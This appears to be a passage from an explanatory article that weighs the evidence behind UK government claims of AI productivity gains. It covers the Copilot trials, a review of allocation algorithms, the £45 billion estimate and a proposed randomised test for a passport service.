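In *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) turned the criteria into three broad domains and argued that evaluators should draw on all of them. How much checking a system needs depends on its use. For their example, software that suggests links on a government website, good documentation might be enough. If a health service used similar software to recommend medication, a person might also need to approve each recommendation, and that person's time would reduce any saving.

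### Large gains in research papers

In *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023), Straub and five colleagues used these domains to review 75 research papers on algorithms that decide who gets a scarce public resource, such as a slot in an operating theatre, a donor organ or a place in housing for homeless people. They recorded whether each paper compared its algorithm with existing practice. Among the papers that gave figures for both, the algorithms on average improved waiting times by 49%, the use of resources by 46% and survival or similar measures of success by 20%.

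Citizens care about these outcomes, and the gains are far larger than a minute per transaction. But the averages leave out every paper that gave no figures, and researchers with disappointing results may be less likely to give them. Researchers also usually judge an algorithm by the same measure they designed it to minimise. An algorithm built to shorten the average wait will tend to do well on average waits, even if some of the sickest patients now wait longer.

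Few of the papers would have revealed such a problem. Only 32% included an ethical reason for the algorithm's objective, or input on it from experts or guidelines, and only three of the 75 included a check for bias. The reviewers conclude that wider use of such algorithms could bring considerable gains across the public sector, but they did not record which of the algorithms anyone had put into use, and 71% of the papers were about healthcare.

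### The Copilot trials

The largest British trial concerned ordinary office work. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), said that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

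Near the end of the trial, a survey asked users to choose a range for their daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. Nobody timed the users' work, and there was no comparison group.

The survey had 7,115 responses, so about 64% of licence holders did not answer. Those who did were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't answer saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but we can't tell from the survey how far it is from the truth.

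*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) looked more closely at how staff used the department's own 1,000 licences. It analysed week-long diaries from 300 users, who recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The department usefully corrected for wasted work by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the user had thrown away what Copilot produced or had done the task only because Copilot was there.

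| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a colleague marked the results without knowing which were which. Copilot users summarised two reports more accurately than the others, and in under 13 minutes instead of almost 42. They made a presentation slide in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those made without Copilot scored 5. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown that Copilot saved time on data analysis. With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, if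 the evaluators had only surveyed people about time, they would have counted the inaccurate slides as a success.

The most recent of the three evaluations is the best designed. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence, and used regression to adjust for differences between the two groups. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

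The estimate of 19 minutes saved depends heavily on adjusting for users' interest in AI. With no adjustments the estimate was 10 minutes, and allowing for grade, age, gender, health and type of job barely changed it. Allowing for interest in AI then raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The department's explanation is that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides some of the saving in a simple comparison. That may be right, but the department asked users about their initial interest only after they had spent months with Copilot, and it acknowledges that the experience could have influenced their answers.

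The 19 minutes also appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. The department estimated the time saved on each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155, more than a third of a working day, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them over an hour a day. It's hard to see how both sets of answers could be accurate.

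The department acknowledges the other weaknesses. It had no measurements from before the trial, and it gave licences to volunteers and people whom colleagues had nominated. It gave none to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so the results provide little evidence about the decision-based services in Straub's study.

### Whether the saved time became output

None of the three evaluations shows that officials produced more or better work. The Government Digital Service could not identify how people spent the time they saved. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who answered a question about the saved time said they had used it for other work tasks, and 73% of users said the quality of their work had improved, but nobody examined the work itself.

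The Department for Business and Trade came closest to checking. It asked a handful of staff without Copilot whether colleagues who had it were getting more done, and they hadn't noticed any improvement. The department found no "robust evidence" that the time savings were raising productivity. This is weaker than finding no gain, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. Some users said they had spent the saved time on strategy or policy. Others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit them but does not add to the department's output, at least in the short run.

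Saving time on one task can also save less time on the final product. In a government trial of AI coding assistants, developers reported saving 56 minutes a day. The evaluators warned that answers about different tasks might overlap and that users' estimates might be optimistic, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

Even if the developers did save that much, people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and AI may speed up those steps less than it speeds up writing the code. Public services have similar bottlenecks. If a visa application spends three weeks waiting for a security check, drafting the decision letter in half the time hardly shortens the applicant's wait.

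### The £45 billion estimate

When the UK government announced the results of the Copilot trial, it linked them to its "push to save £45 billion" by using technology to create a leaner state. That figure comes from the government's January 2025 State of Digital Government Review, which estimated the potential yearly savings and productivity benefits if the whole public sector made full use of digital technology. The estimate covers much more than AI assistants.

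The time saved in the Copilot trial could account for very little of the £45 billion. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. If all 500,000 or so civil servants saved that much, and each cost the government £40,000 a year (an invented figure), the time would be worth about £1.2 billion a year before paying for licences, or less than 3% of the total. Most of the money would have to come from other technology or from the rest of the public sector, such as the health service.

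In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing that criticised claims of this kind. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the institute warned that a single estimate can influence decisions to spend billions and to reshape the work of thousands of civil servants. The institute found that most studies measure time or cost and ignore whether services get better or fairer. Many also leave out the lifetime cost of the technology, or what else the money could have bought. The institute also objected to industry involvement in research, selective use of positive findings and a lack of studies that follow AI use over time. It wants researchers to report ranges instead of single numbers, and to track error rates and access to services as well as time.

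Several of these criticisms fit the Copilot evaluations. The two departments' trials lasted three and six months. The Government Digital Service reported that 85% of users thought Copilot was good value for their organisation, but users are poor judges of that because they don't pay for the licences. The Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a separate assessment.

The government has reasons not to wait for better evidence. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, an article about the institute's research, notes that British productivity has stayed low for at least two decades. AI also changes quickly, so by the time a perfect study is finished, the product it tested may no longer exist. In the 2022 review, Straub, Margetts and their colleagues wrote that well-designed tools could help governments deliver services with "unprecedented speed", and they wanted governments to try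 systems out in controlled settings while research continued.

These are good reasons to start trials early, but not to cut a budget in advance by the amount a trial might save. A department can stop using a tool that disappoints, but it is much harder to rehire experienced caseworkers if the expected saving doesn't materialise. The same review cites a comparative study in which half of governments' decisions to pause or cancel automated systems involved doubts about whether the systems worked.

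### A test for one service

A single service could learn more than the Copilot trials showed. Suppose a passport service, whose 40 teams decide 100,000 applications a year, wants to know whether it is worth buying an AI system that checks documents and drafts decisions.

A passport service would start by recording its normal performance for about three months before anyone has the AI system. The Department for Business and Trade planned something like this for Redbox, another AI tool. According to its blog post *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025), users would fill in one survey before they got access and another afterwards. The passport service can do better than a survey because its case-management software could log when an official opens and closes each application.

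The service would then draw lots to choose 20 teams to get the system first, so that the enthusiasts don't all end up in one group. It would choose whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues share work and tips. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, has used random assignment in a pilot study of whether AI makes people more productive at simulated work tasks. Those tasks are designed to require no specialist knowledge, so the method can isolate the effect of AI on a task, but not on a service with backlogs, difficult cases and appeals.

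Handling time should count every minute an official spends on an application, including checking the AI's work and reopening a case to correct it. The analysis should cover all the applications in the 20 teams, even those where officials ignored the system. Otherwise it would measure only the cases where people expected the system to help.

Experienced officials would measure errors by deciding a random sample of applications again, without knowing which team had handled them. The service would also count how many applicants appeal and how many win, over several months because appeals arrive late. A low appeal rate is only reassuring if applicants know that AI played a part and how to challenge the result. Comparing error rates by applicants' age, disability and place of birth would show whether the system treats some groups worse.

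Suppose the test gives these results:

| | Teams with the system | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per application, before | 60 | 60 |
| Minutes per application, after | 51 | 57 |
| Wrong decisions, before | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions, after | 5% | 4% |

The teams with the system are nine minutes faster per application than before, but the other teams improved by three minutes without it, so the system saved six. It also caused one extra wrong decision in every 100. If each takes two hours to correct, that adds an average of 1.2 minutes per application and reduces the saving to 4.8 minutes. At 39p a minute, the saving is worth about £1.90. If licences, training, maintenance and connections to older computer systems cost £1.20 per application, the service saves about 70p on each one. It might still reject the system, because the 70p doesn't include the harm a wrong refusal does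 to the applicant.

Small savings are hard to detect. If handling times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the service needs roughly 700 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a six-minute difference. It would need about 25,000 in each group to detect the one-minute saving on which Straub's figure of 1,200 person-years is based. Assigning whole teams to each group raises both numbers, because applications handled by the same team tend to resemble each other. The median service in Straub's study handles 44,000 transactions a year, too few to reliably confirm a one-minute saving within a year.

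Finally, the service has to check how the freed time is used. If all 40 teams adopted the system, saving 4.8 minutes on each of 100,000 applications would free 8,000 hours a year. Officials could use those hours to decide about 8,000 more applications from a backlog, which would raise the output figures, or the service could pay for less overtime, which would reduce the spending in its accounts. If neither figure changes, managers need to find out how the hours were used before they count them as a gain.
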